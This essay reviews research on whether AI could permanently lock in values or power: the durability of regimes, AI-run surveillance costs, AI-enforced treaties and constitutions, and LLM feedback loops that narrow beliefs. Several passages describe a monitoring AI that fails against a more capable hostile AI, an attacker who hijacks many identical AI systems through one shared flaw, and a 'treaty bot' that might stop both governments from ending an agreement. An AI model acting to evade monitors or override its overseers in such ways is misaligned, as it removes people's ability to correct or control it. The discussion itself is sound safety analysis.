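Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it.

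Outsiders can also change a society without conquering it. While Japan was largely isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government took up firearms again, presumably because it feared the well-armed foreigners. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

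If one government ruled the whole world, no foreign country could invade it or offer its people a tempting alternative. Finnveden and colleagues only need to show that the leading powers could set up such a government if they wanted to. They add that a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so the fact that none has existed yet is weak evidence about the future.

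States have also become fewer and larger over the long run. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimated that the effective number of separate political entities, weighted by population, fell from about a thousand to 15 over 5,000 years. If the trend continued, only one would remain by around the year 4000. This extrapolation deserves little weight, because states may have grown larger for reasons that would not lead the last few to merge.

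A world government would also turn some external threats into internal ones, since a region that might have invaded as an independent country could try to secede as a province. The argument therefore depends more on whether the institution can prevent rebellion.

### Ageing and death

When a dictator dies, the successor may have different ideas. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Democracies change more continuously, as younger voters replace older ones.

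Caplan has estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia today if he had been able to live for ever. Anders Sandberg disagreed in an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He had used databases of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the chance of losing power. His method was a Cox proportional hazards model, which is a standard way to separate one factor's influence on the risk of an event from that of others. When he removed the effect of age, he found that dictators would rule for only four years longer than the present average of about 12 years.

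According to Sandberg, few dictators die at home in bed, and most lose power to the people around them. A new dictator is in great danger because many enemies are nearby. The danger falls as the dictator gets rid of rivals, and later rises slowly, partly because of age.

Old age probably didn't end most of the reigns that Haywood and colleagues studied, because they ended at a constant rate, while a person's risk of dying rises with age. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that a dictator's death usually leaves the system in place. That doesn't quite contradict Caplan, since a ruling party can survive its leader and still change its policies. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators rose from 55 to 65 after 1950, while that of democratic leaders stayed at about 55. Nyrup considers three explanations, including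 medical progress.

Caplan and Sandberg disagree by more than the difference between Stalin and an average dictator might suggest. Stalin died 65 years before the interview, and Caplan's 80% chance of him ruling throughout that time implies an annual risk of losing power of about 0.34%. A dictator who faced a constant risk and ruled for 16 years on average would have an annual risk of 6.25%, and about a 2% chance of lasting another 65 years. An established tyrant who had already killed his rivals would be safer, but he would have to be about eighteen times safer for Caplan to be right.

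For lock-in, however, exceptional dictators matter more than the average one. An average gain of four years could mean that one dictator in 250 rules for an extra thousand years and the rest gain nothing. Sandberg's data could not show whether such a dictator is possible, because no ruler has ever had the chance to rule that long. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues cited his results as forthcoming, and he does not seem to have published them in full since.

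AI systems with backup copies would remove the ruler's death as a cause of change more thoroughly than medicine could, because assassins and accidents would not force a succession either. But if Sandberg is right, this alone would not make a regime much more durable. It would matter more that the ruler no longer had to depend on ambitious colleagues.

### New technology that favours new values

Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchical government. Finnveden and colleagues think this probably made people more accepting of hierarchy than their egalitarian ancestors. Technology can also change which ideas spread, as when the printing press helped Protestantism grow.

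Technological change would end at technological maturity, when all major technologies have been invented, but it might stop threatening a dominant institution much earlier. New technology can shift power between groups that start out fairly equal if one group's values suit the technology better. If one group already has overwhelming power and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it wants, a new invention is unlikely to let a powerless group overtake it.

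AI systems may also need less ideology than people do. A king whose subjects have egalitarian instincts may be safer if they believe that God chose him. An AI could share the institution's goal without needing beliefs to justify it. The institution could then adopt any useful technology without having to change its values.

This reasoning is more convincing for an institution that cares only about keeping power than for one that also makes promises to its citizens. Suppose a world government is committed to staying in office, obeying the public and leaving people free to believe what they like. Then a new way of communicating leads most citizens to want a different government. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the institution would have to give up one of its three commitments. It might survive, but it would no longer preserve everything it was supposed to.

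### Rebellion and the need for supporters

Some rebellions succeed because people on whom the state depends take part or stand aside. In September 2006, for instance, a bloodless coup ended Thailand's 1997 constitution, which many people had considered a model of good design. Other rebellions succeed even though the state's supporters fight to stop them. (Coups can also preserve a regime, by removing a leader who wants to change it.)

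Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could prevent both kinds if it could produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems.

At present a general strike can paralyse a country, and a government may fall within days if its soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. In an AI-run regime, AI systems would command the army, produce the energy, run the factories and do the administrative work. Strikes and refusals would therefore deprive the regime of nothing it needed, and citizens could harm it only by attacking it.

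The institution could always outnumber attackers by making more AI systems, as long as it had computers to run them on. In principle, it could assign an AI system to watch each person all day, at least as effectively as a loyal human would. It would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious attempt to overthrow it would probably require many suspicious actions, and the institution could learn from any it missed at first.

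The Chinese government already administers close to a fifth of the world's population, and Finnveden and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to doing the same for the whole world, though it would be a large task. AI might make it easier, since one AI manager could be in many places at once.

Hostile AI systems would be harder to monitor than hostile people. If a hostile system was much more capable than the AI monitoring it, the monitoring AI might not understand the hostile system's actions. The institution might therefore have to use the most advanced AI systems itself or ban any that are more advanced than its own.

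The institution could still let elections decide its policies, but it would listen to its citizens only if its goals required it to. Past rulers have had to keep at least their soldiers and officials content, but an AI-run institution would not have to.

### The cost of watching everyone

One watcher per person would have been far too expensive in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of the leading AI chips of the time, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. Running one such watcher all year would cost

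$10 × 24 × 365 = $87,600

and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion. World output in 2022 was roughly $100 trillion.

| Price of one watcher per hour | Cost per person per year | Cost for eight billion people | Share of 2022 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $87,600 | $700 trillion | 700% |
| $1 | $8,760 | $70 trillion | 70% |
| 10 cents | $876 | $7 trillion | 7% |

The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of six to 300 per decade. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take about eight to 26 years. AGI could also make the world much richer. With a hundredfold fall in the price of computing and a tenfold rise in output, the cost would be 0.7% of output.

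The calculation leaves out building the hardware. In 2022 there were only enough chips to run a few million programs of this size, so the institution would have needed thousands of times more. The calculation also assumes that an AI as capable as a person needs no more computing power than a brain, which is uncertain. Still, both obstacles look temporary, and using one AI per person would be wasteful. If one AI could watch a hundred people, perhaps with simpler software to flag anything unusual, the cost would have been $7 trillion even at 2022 prices.

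Finnveden and colleagues think that far less surveillance would probably be enough. An institution would have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could destroy it or defend territory against it. Until it controlled everything within reach, it might also have to stop them from leaving for parts of space where they could build up a rival civilisation. Any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to prevent the use of weapons capable of worldwide destruction, so some of this surveillance would be needed even without lock-in.

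Dictators also usually try to control what people read and say. A dominant institution would have little need to do this, since the AI systems it relied on would stay loyal whatever the public thought. It might still want to suppress arguments that could unsettle the AI systems themselves, and research into AI better than its own.

Their main uncertainty about how much control would be needed is cybersecurity. In a highly centralised world, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that it couldn't cause in a more divided one.

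This worry seems more fundamental than the amount of surveillance needed, because the argument from numbers assumes that an attacker would have to defeat the AI systems separately. Suppose the institution runs 80 billion of them, ten for every person, and they all have the same flaw. Anyone who found it might gain control of the whole force at once, and the force's size would then help the attacker. Human armies have rarely had this problem, since a plotter has to win over the officers one by one. As with the judges, several different designs would help, but a hostile AI might be much better than people at finding flaws that the designs shared.

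### Natural disasters and the end of the Earth

An institution with copies of its software, machines and supplies all over the world could recover from any local disaster. For global disasters, Finnveden and colleagues begin with Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural disasters is about one in 10,000 this century.

If the risk stayed the same, humanity would have about a 37% chance of escaping such a disaster for a million years. For a 90% chance, the institution would have to be about ten times safer than Ord thinks people are now.

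It seems achievable for an AI-run regime to survive natural disasters. The largest natural risks are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcano eruptions, and pandemics. Diseases do not infect computers. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because they could fill the air with enough dust to block sunlight for years, which would kill plants and the animals that depend on them. AI systems could use nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, and it did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. A much larger one could melt the Earth's surface, but future technology could probably detect and deflect dangerous asteroids.

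AI systems would have some weaknesses that people don't. People can live by farming with simple tools, but computers need spare parts from factories that rely on many specialised suppliers. The institution would therefore have to protect whole industries as well as data. Harmful programs could also emerge by accident, as biological viruses do. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be very unlikely, because evolution needs copying errors and error correction would remove nearly all of them. The institution could also reset systems often and watch for faults that seemed to be spreading.

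The Earth sets a later limit. Scientists expect plants, animals and other complex life to die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, and the sun to engulf the planet in seven to eight billion. To last longer, an institution would have to leave or prevent this with some enormous feat of engineering. It would have plenty of time to reach other solar systems.

An AI-run regime could limit itself to a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would take only a few years to arrive. If it spread across the galaxy or beyond, its most distant parts could no longer communicate. Finnveden and colleagues think values could remain locked in even then, provided each expedition left with stable values and good error correction. Two branches that met again might have developed different ways of pursuing the same goal, but both could carry the same rules for settling disagreements.

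More branches also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If a civilisation founded a million colonies and each had a 99.99% chance of keeping its values, on average about a hundred would still change. Nearly all the colonies would keep the original values, unless those hundred grew faster than the others or conquered them.

### Alien civilisations

Neither surveillance nor military dominance on Earth would protect an institution from aliens, who might already be more powerful at first contact. Finnveden and colleagues regard this as the main exception to their argument. The result would depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. If no civilisation could seize or destroy another's territory, each could keep whatever it had locked in. If invasion were possible, the outcome would be hard to predict.

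Any meeting with aliens is probably a long way off. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 model by T. Cook in which a civilisation from Earth takes billions of years to see another one, even assuming aliens are fairly common. Aliens are therefore a serious problem for the claim that an institution could last trillions of years, but hardly affect the claim that one could last for the next few million.

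Eventually this danger would pass. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have made it impossible to travel beyond the few dozen nearest galaxies. If a single institution controlled such a group of galaxies by then, nobody outside could ever reach it.

Finnveden and colleagues are correspondingly less confident about the longest periods. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, and would put the probability at no less than 20%. The universe is only about 13 billion years old, and people have studied it scientifically for a few hundred years, so there could be physical events that nobody has had time to observe.

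### Are there other causes?

Finnveden and colleagues say that their four causes overlap and are not exhaustive. Some regimes have clearly ended for other reasons. Ciliberti suggests that major climate crises and natural catastrophes have brought down large empires, and *The vulnerability of aging states* adds droughts and earthquakes. The institution's reserves might be enough to deal with such disasters.

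A regime's own ruler can also destroy it. In the 2007 version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins and colleagues describe executive ambition as a principal threat to constitutions. A president can tear up the constitution to stay in office without a foreign invasion, a rebellion or a new technology. AI could make this easier if the systems that replace generals and judges are loyal to whoever holds office, because no one would be left to refuse an illegal order. To protect a constitution, its founders would have to make the AI systems loyal to it, even against the head of state.

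There may also be a more basic cause behind the usual explanations. Scheffer and colleagues call conquests, coups and droughts the proximate causes of collapse, and think it just as important to understand why some states can withstand them and others can't. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, describes such events as triggers whose effect depends on the society's internal dynamics. The rise in risk over the first 200 years suggests that something slowly weakens states. Nobody has established what it is, so it's hard to say whether it would affect an institution with no human staff. For example, loyal AI might prevent the gradual spread of corruption among officials, but if the cause is rules and systems growing too complicated to repair, AI might have the same problem.

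A cause of collapse that was rare in the past could still end a regime over a million years. Suppose one in a hundred of the collapses in Ciliberti's data had a cause that nobody has thought of, and AI removes every other danger. The mean lifespan would rise from 298 years to about 30,000, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but far short of a million. Historians might never notice such a cause, because if it produced one collapse in a hundred on average, there is an 18% chance that it would not appear even once among 168 empires.

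The historical record therefore can't confirm that a list of causes is complete enough. It also can't refute the claim of extreme stability, because none of those empires had a staff that never died, shared its goals and kept copies of everything. If an AI-run institution survived its first thousand years, that alone would still be consistent with a risk of collapse as high as 26% per century. By the arithmetic used for the judges' test cases, it would take about 28 million years without a collapse to show from experience alone that the risk was low enough for the institution to last a million years. Any earlier confidence would have to come from understanding how the institution worked.

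Past experience is a much better guide to the period before an institution becomes dominant than to the period after, because the institution still has rivals and still depends on human soldiers and officials. If it took a century to replace those people and faced the ordinary risks of an empire in the meantime, it would have a 28.5% chance of falling before it finished.

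## Can lock-in come about gradually or without a single ruler?

A dominant institution could arise only if the great powers agreed on it or one of them defeated the rest. Finnveden and colleagues thought that values might also stabilize without such an institution and without anyone trying to lock them in.

### Stability by default

They name four conditions that might be enough in combination:

- **Technological maturity.** No new inventions remain that could shift power between groups or change how ideas spread.
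- **Human immortality.** Values no longer change because one generation replaces another.
- **Cheap, stable alignment.** Anyone can have AI systems that reliably pursue whatever goal they are given.
- **Equal capability.** AI systems are equally good at gaining wealth and power whatever their final goals, so no set of values has a competitive advantage.

Finnveden and colleagues consider this combination "not very unlikely". People would want longer lives and reliable AI for ordinary reasons, so they could bring most of it about without thinking about the far future.

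However, equal capability may not be enough to end competition between values. Suppose two groups start with the same wealth and equally good AI, but one prefers to save more, so its wealth grows 0.1% a year faster. After 1,000 years it is 2.7 times as rich as the other group, and after 10,000 years about 22,000 times as rich. Power would keep moving towards thrifty groups until growth stopped, perhaps because every resource within reach had an owner who could defend it. The four conditions also don't prevent an immortal person from changing their mind.

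### Raising stability in stages

People who want stability need not achieve all of it at once. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruling group could first secure enough stability to last a few decades. It could use that time to learn how to build more stable AI and put off deciding what to preserve. For example, a group unsure of its values might first prevent wars and coups, then reflect for several hundred years, growing more confident and less likely to change course. Its values could end up extremely stable without any identifiable moment of lock-in.

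The first stage might require only self-interest. If AGI greatly sped up technological and political change, a person could live through many wars and shifts of power. Leaders who only wanted to survive and keep their positions might therefore set up central enforcement of international agreements, or continuous vetting of the AI systems that run the state. These measures have large fixed costs. Once leaders had paid them, extending stability much further might add little expense, although Finnveden and colleagues accept that other costs could rise.

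In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines the leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 years in power likely, and then use the 20 to secure another 40.

Whether such leaders could stay in power indefinitely depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years. With a 10% chance of losing power in every period, the leaders would have a 17% chance of getting through all 17. If the risk instead halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power would be about 81%, and almost nine-tenths of the total risk would come in the first 70 years.

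The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks the US Founding Fathers may already have passed it. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted about 250 years in modified but recognisable form. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and then builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, the Founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have preferred.

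This illustrates well how an early, limited success could become permanent, but it is a less convincing example of predictable influence, because nobody in 1787 could have foreseen the last step. The original constitution also protected slavery, which ended only after a civil war, so later generations did much to determine which of the Founders' values survived.

### Mechanisms that don't need a world ruler

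MacAskill describes several other ways values or power could persist. None requires a world government, though some would be more effective under one.

| Mechanism | Who would use it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | A single country | Aligned AGI that runs or supervises its army and police |
| AI-enforced treaty | Two or more rival states | Aligned AGI, and a way to verify the goals of each other's AI systems |
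| Immortality | Rulers, or anyone with lasting wealth or influence | A way to stop ageing, or to run minds on computers |
| Designed beings | AI developers, parents or governments | Control over the preferences of new AI systems or children |
| Self-modification | Individuals, especially digital people | The ability to edit their own beliefs and preferences |
| Defence-dominance | Any group that holds territory | Technology that makes territory much easier to hold than to take |

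A country could enforce a constitution using the same safeguards as a worldwide institution would. This would matter in the long run if the country later became dominant or could keep a stable share of world power.

#### Treaties and irrevocable commitments

AI could also help rivals make promises they can't make credibly today. Suppose two equally strong states each hold 50 units of territory, and one expects that in twenty years the other will be strong enough to demand 70 of the 100 units. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses the equivalent of 10 units whoever wins. The declining state can expect 40 units from fighting and only 30 from waiting, so it has a reason to attack. The rising state could promise not to use its future strength, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise.

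Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold a compromise, and give them enough military power to enforce it. In an example with two equally strong states, both would prefer a permanent equal division, worth 50 units each, to a war. Neither state wants to rule the world, but a border based on their equal strength when they signed could last as long as the AI systems.

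Verification would probably be the hardest part. MacAskill notes that each state would need proof that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require much better interpretability. Each would also need to be sure that the other had no hidden forces.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider "treaty bots", third-party AI systems that would enforce an agreement between two countries. They warn that such an agreement could continue even if both sides came to regret it. Two governments can end an ordinary treaty if both want to, but a treaty bot might stop them. The designers could avoid this by allowing changes that both sides accept, and the treaty would still protect each side from the other.

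A country could also bind itself without a partner. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country itself. The threat might deter attackers. But if the system mistook an accident for an attack, the government might be unable to stop the retaliation.

#### Immortality, designed beings and self-modification

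Technology that makes a ruler immortal could also let him copy himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would reduce the danger from ambitious colleagues but might not remove it, since each copy might want to be in charge.

People could also pass on their values without living forever. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule over citizens designed to approve of the regime, and would not need to watch them.

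The same technology could stop moral change in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work in a similar way. If so, parents and companies could end it by giving each new generation the moral views of the present one. They could do this through millions of separate decisions, without coordinating. But nearly everyone would have to make much the same choice, since a minority who left their children free to disagree could keep change going.

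Self-modification would let people control their own future values. A religious believer might make their faith immune to evidence, and a political extremist might do the same with loyalty to a party. MacAskill also expects social pressure on people with ordinary views, who might have to prove their sincerity by making their opposition to racism or communism unshakeable. Some changes would last because the person would not want to reverse them. For example, someone might give themselves a desire to obey a religious teacher and a desire to keep that desire. This matters for the long-term future mainly if the people who modify themselves also keep power for a very long time.

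#### Defence-dominance and the settlement of space

If holding territory became much easier than taking it, several rival powers could survive indefinitely, and whoever held a territory first could keep it. Such periods have always ended on Earth. MacAskill mentions castles and trench warfare, which favoured defenders until attackers found new methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against, so the next such period might not come soon.

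In space, defenders may have the advantage over attackers. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that attacks would take a lot of resources because of the distances between stars, and that people would have less reason to launch them. A defender could also surround a star system with dust, which would destroy almost anything that arrived at close to the speed of light. They acknowledge that they know of no standard analysis of the question, and that popular fiction usually gives the advantage to the attacker. The dust argument is also incomplete, because an attacker could slow down before arriving, although this would give the defender more warning. Defenders could plausibly have the advantage in space, but the evidence is too weak to support a confident forecast.

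If it holds, the first division of the stars could matter enormously. Under a rule of "finders keepers", whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began would own nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour the richest. Even a carefully designed scheme could lock in its designers' mistakes. MacAskill expects some owners to sell or give away star systems, but what each group ended up with would still depend heavily on its initial share.

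There might be little time to agree on a scheme. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun produces enough energy in under a minute to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. That is about one for every reachable galaxy, and each probe could carry the information and machinery to start an industry. They compare this to Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. The modern Russian state is still powerful largely because of that land, despite the revolutions in between.

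The Russian example also shows the limits of this mechanism, because Russia kept most of its territory while its rulers and official ideology changed completely. Similarly, defence-dominance would protect the owners of a star system from conquest, but their values could still change. To lock in their values as well, they would need one of the other mechanisms.

### Does AI already narrow what people believe?

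All these mechanisms depend on future technology, but today's language models might already be making people's values more alike. Developers train the models on what people write and prefer, people pick up ideas from the models, and developers then train the next models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

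#### A model of the loop

Their mathematical model has one AI and several users all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells the AI their current estimate, and the AI combines these estimates and tells everyone the result. The users treat the result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count the same evidence again in each round.

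Suppose the AI discounts each user's confidence by a factor λ₁, and each user discounts the AI's confidence by λ₂. With N − 1 users, one trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements outweigh all later ones. With 100 users, this happens if both discount factors are above 0.1. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the group found the right answer when the product was 0.9, but settled on a wrong one in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

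The result is less alarming than it sounds, because "wrong" only means "not exactly right". The users' measurements have no systematic bias in this model, so the average of 100 people's early measurements would usually be quite accurate. The loop would do much more harm if nearly everyone started with the same prejudice and better evidence came later. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, and that fact-checking could weaken the loop.

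They then simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read and summarised all their opinions. The group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 on all four topics. In one case, the average opinion moved from close to 0.5 to about 0.9.

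People may not behave like this. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read comments from the same forum and, on average, moved slightly towards more balanced positions. Language models were poor at reproducing how people changed their minds. In another simulation, reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral also pulled a group's opinions away from the extremes.

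#### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then took the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion and measured how far apart those in people's messages were on the tree.

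By this measure, diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. However, the trend in diversity turned downwards after each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of one of these models. Gradual changes in the world or in the website's users shouldn't cause a sudden bend on exactly those dates, so this is some evidence that the new versions were responsible.

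Qiu and colleagues looked at the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals were changing. All six measures showed less diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the declines.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but later work gives reasons for caution. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat has an unusually large share of expert users and automated requests. Individual Copilot users changed their habits little, and most of the change in the whole population came from new users who behaved differently. A fall in diversity on WildChat could have a similar cause, especially if a new version suddenly attracted different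 people.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also used WildChat and found that 246 people worded their requests in more varied ways when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because wording is not the same as values. But the concepts in a request aren't a direct measure of values either, since someone who asks a chatbot about tax forms instead of religion hasn't necessarily become less religious.

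Experiments can measure beliefs more directly. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that conversations with six language models shifted the opinions of 4,088 Americans in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue in depth. The six models had very similar effects, which could make people's opinions more alike if the pattern continued. Unlike deliberative polls, the conversations did not detectably reduce polarisation.

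For *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to give advice on real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. Even so, the people who talked to a chatbot shifted their priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones immediately afterwards, compared with those who only read the text. The shift had almost vanished by the next task, and the researchers found no sign that people's values had become more alike.

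The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot that was trying to change their moral judgements, and the effects lasted two weeks. This work shows that AI can influence values, but that the effect of a short, neutral conversation soon fades. It didn't test the effect of consulting the same assistant every day for years.

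#### Assistants that remember who you were

A personal assistant could slow down changes in values even if it never made people more alike. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled users whose assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what they used to believe. Meanwhile, the values that would suit society best keep changing at a steady speed v. In the simplest version, with one user, the user's values eventually trail behind by

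(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Here w is how quickly the user learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. With α and λ both at their default of 0.1, the user trails twice as far behind as someone with no assistant, or 11 times as far behind if the assistant updates ten times more slowly.

Tomašev and colleagues call this a risk of value lock-in, but the formula describes a delay. Once the gap has opened, the user's values change as fast as the surroundings do. In one of their simulations, people with strongly influential assistants seemed trapped after a sudden change in society, but the run ended 120 steps after the change, and the model's basic equations imply that they would eventually have caught up. A delay could still do lasting damage if society had to respond quickly to a new danger.

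### Decades and millennia

Researchers could learn a good deal about the coming decades by following the same people for years or randomly varying which models people use. But a short study can miss forces that determine the eventual result, as an invented example shows.

Suppose AI removes 1% of the remaining diversity in a society's values each year. In one scenario, nothing replaces what is lost. In the other, people recover 1% of all the diversity lost so far each year, for instance by rediscovering old ideas or inventing new ones.

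| Time | Diversity left with no recovery | Diversity left with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 50 years | 61% | 68% |
| 1,000 years | Less than 0.01% | 50% |

A one-year study could not tell these futures apart, because almost no diversity has been lost yet, so there is almost nothing to recover. A fifty-year study probably could, but it would not show what happens over a thousand years. Projecting that far would mean assuming that both rates stayed the same while people replaced their AI systems many times.

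To study longer periods, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used history. In *ProgressGym*, they trained 18 language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century, two for each century, to stand in for the people of the time. They used these models to build three benchmarks. The first tests whether an AI can keep up with changing values, and the second tests whether it can predict later ones. In the third, the AI and the simulated people influence each other, and the researchers compare the result with what people came to believe.

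The early results were exploratory. Extending past changes in values in a straight line never scored best on any benchmark, which suggests that moral change is hard to forecast even in hindsight. The texts were almost entirely in English, and the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The scoring also rewards closeness to later values, so it can't identify when people's values got worse. The simulation covers nine centuries in only nine steps, all from a period when AI had no influence on people.

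The feedback loop, like an arrangement that rests only on switching costs, has no enforcer, so we have little reason to expect it to hold values in place for millennia. Its effects could last much longer if it narrowed people's views shortly before they wrote an AI-enforced constitution, designed their successors or divided up the stars.

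## How likely is it that anything will be locked in?

Values or power could become permanently fixed in several ways, but that doesn't mean they will. Finnveden and colleagues give probabilities only for whether lasting stability is possible. They are most confident that it is possible for millions of years on Earth. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it is more likely than not to be possible even for a trillion years, though they consider a probability of at least 20% the more robust estimate.

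These figures give only an upper limit on the chance of lock-in. Suppose someone thinks a trillion-year society is 60% likely to be possible, and that if it is possible, there is a 30% chance that anyone will create one. The overall chance is then 18%, and it could not exceed 60% even if everyone wanted such a society.

The 2022 paper has only one short section on whether people would create stable institutions, so it fixed only part of the weakness Karnofsky had admitted in the "most important century" argument. He thought most of that argument would hold without lock-in. If AI soon automates scientific research and the world passes from human control to digital people or misaligned AI, people alive now have the last chance to shape that change, even if billions of unpredictable years follow. Lock-in would raise the stakes, but Karnofsky was "far from confident" in the reasoning for it.

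### A fixed chance every year

The paper's main reason for expecting lock-in is a point about probability. If a society has a fixed chance p of entering a stable state each year, the chance that it does so within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of lock-in is 0.1% every year, the chance that it happens within a thousand years is 63%, and within five thousand years it is more than 99%. If the annual chance is one in a million, it takes a million years to reach 63%, but that is short compared with the trillions of years a civilisation could last.

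Karnofsky had made a similar point without the formula. A society has to keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it, but a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to bring it about. Digital people could also experience time faster than we do. If they lived a hundred times faster, and the risk depended on how much time they experienced, a calendar decade would carry the same 63% risk as a thousand years.

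However, a constant chance is a strong assumption. If the chance started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the total chance of ever entering a stable state would be only about 18%. Finnveden and colleagues reply that many stable states don't seem too unlikely today, so if they all became permanently very unlikely, something important about the world would have settled. That would itself be a minimal kind of stability. This seems right, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because a world that had permanently ruled out dictatorship and every fixed creed would count as stable, and so would a world in which humans had died out.

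The formula also assumes that no society ever leaves a stable state. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, compares a civilisation's goals to a golf ball that rolls about until it falls into a hole. The ball stays there unless something knocks it out or destroys the course, and it might never fall in at all. Suppose a society enters a stable state at 0.1% a year and leaves it at 0.01% a year. In the long run, the share of time that it spends there is

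0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 91%

Each stable period would last 10,000 years on average, with gaps of about 1,000 years between periods. A million years would contain about 91 such periods, perhaps with different values each time. None would be permanent, so this would not be lock-in. For a single period to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk of it ending would have to be about 950 times lower.

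Some stable states may be much harder to leave than others, in which case the argument still partly holds. Suppose the same society also has a 0.001% chance each year, whenever it is between stable periods, of creating an AI-enforced order that has only a one-in-ten-million annual chance of ending. The society would take about 1.1 million years on average to create this order for the first time, but in the long run it would spend 90% of its time under it. The conclusion can therefore hold even if the society leaves many stable states, as long as it can reach at least one that is almost impossible to leave. But this process favours the states that are hardest to leave, whether or not anyone would have chosen them.

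### Who would want lasting stability?

The yearly chance of lock-in depends partly on how many powerful people want to make something permanent. Some past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence over the future, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the temptation to extend far beyond dictators. Libertarians, for example, might want permanent limits on interference with people's freedom. People who are very unsure what they value might want to guarantee good conditions for later generations to work it out.

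Fear is another motive. Many groups would agree that nobody should use a weapon capable of ending civilisation even once, and a permanent ban requires a permanent enforcer. People who dislike lock-in may also pursue it because they fear that someone else will lock in something worse. MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay that it could seem morally reckless to leave your values unprotected if a fascist regime might later take over, and that a fascist would feel the same about liberal democracy.

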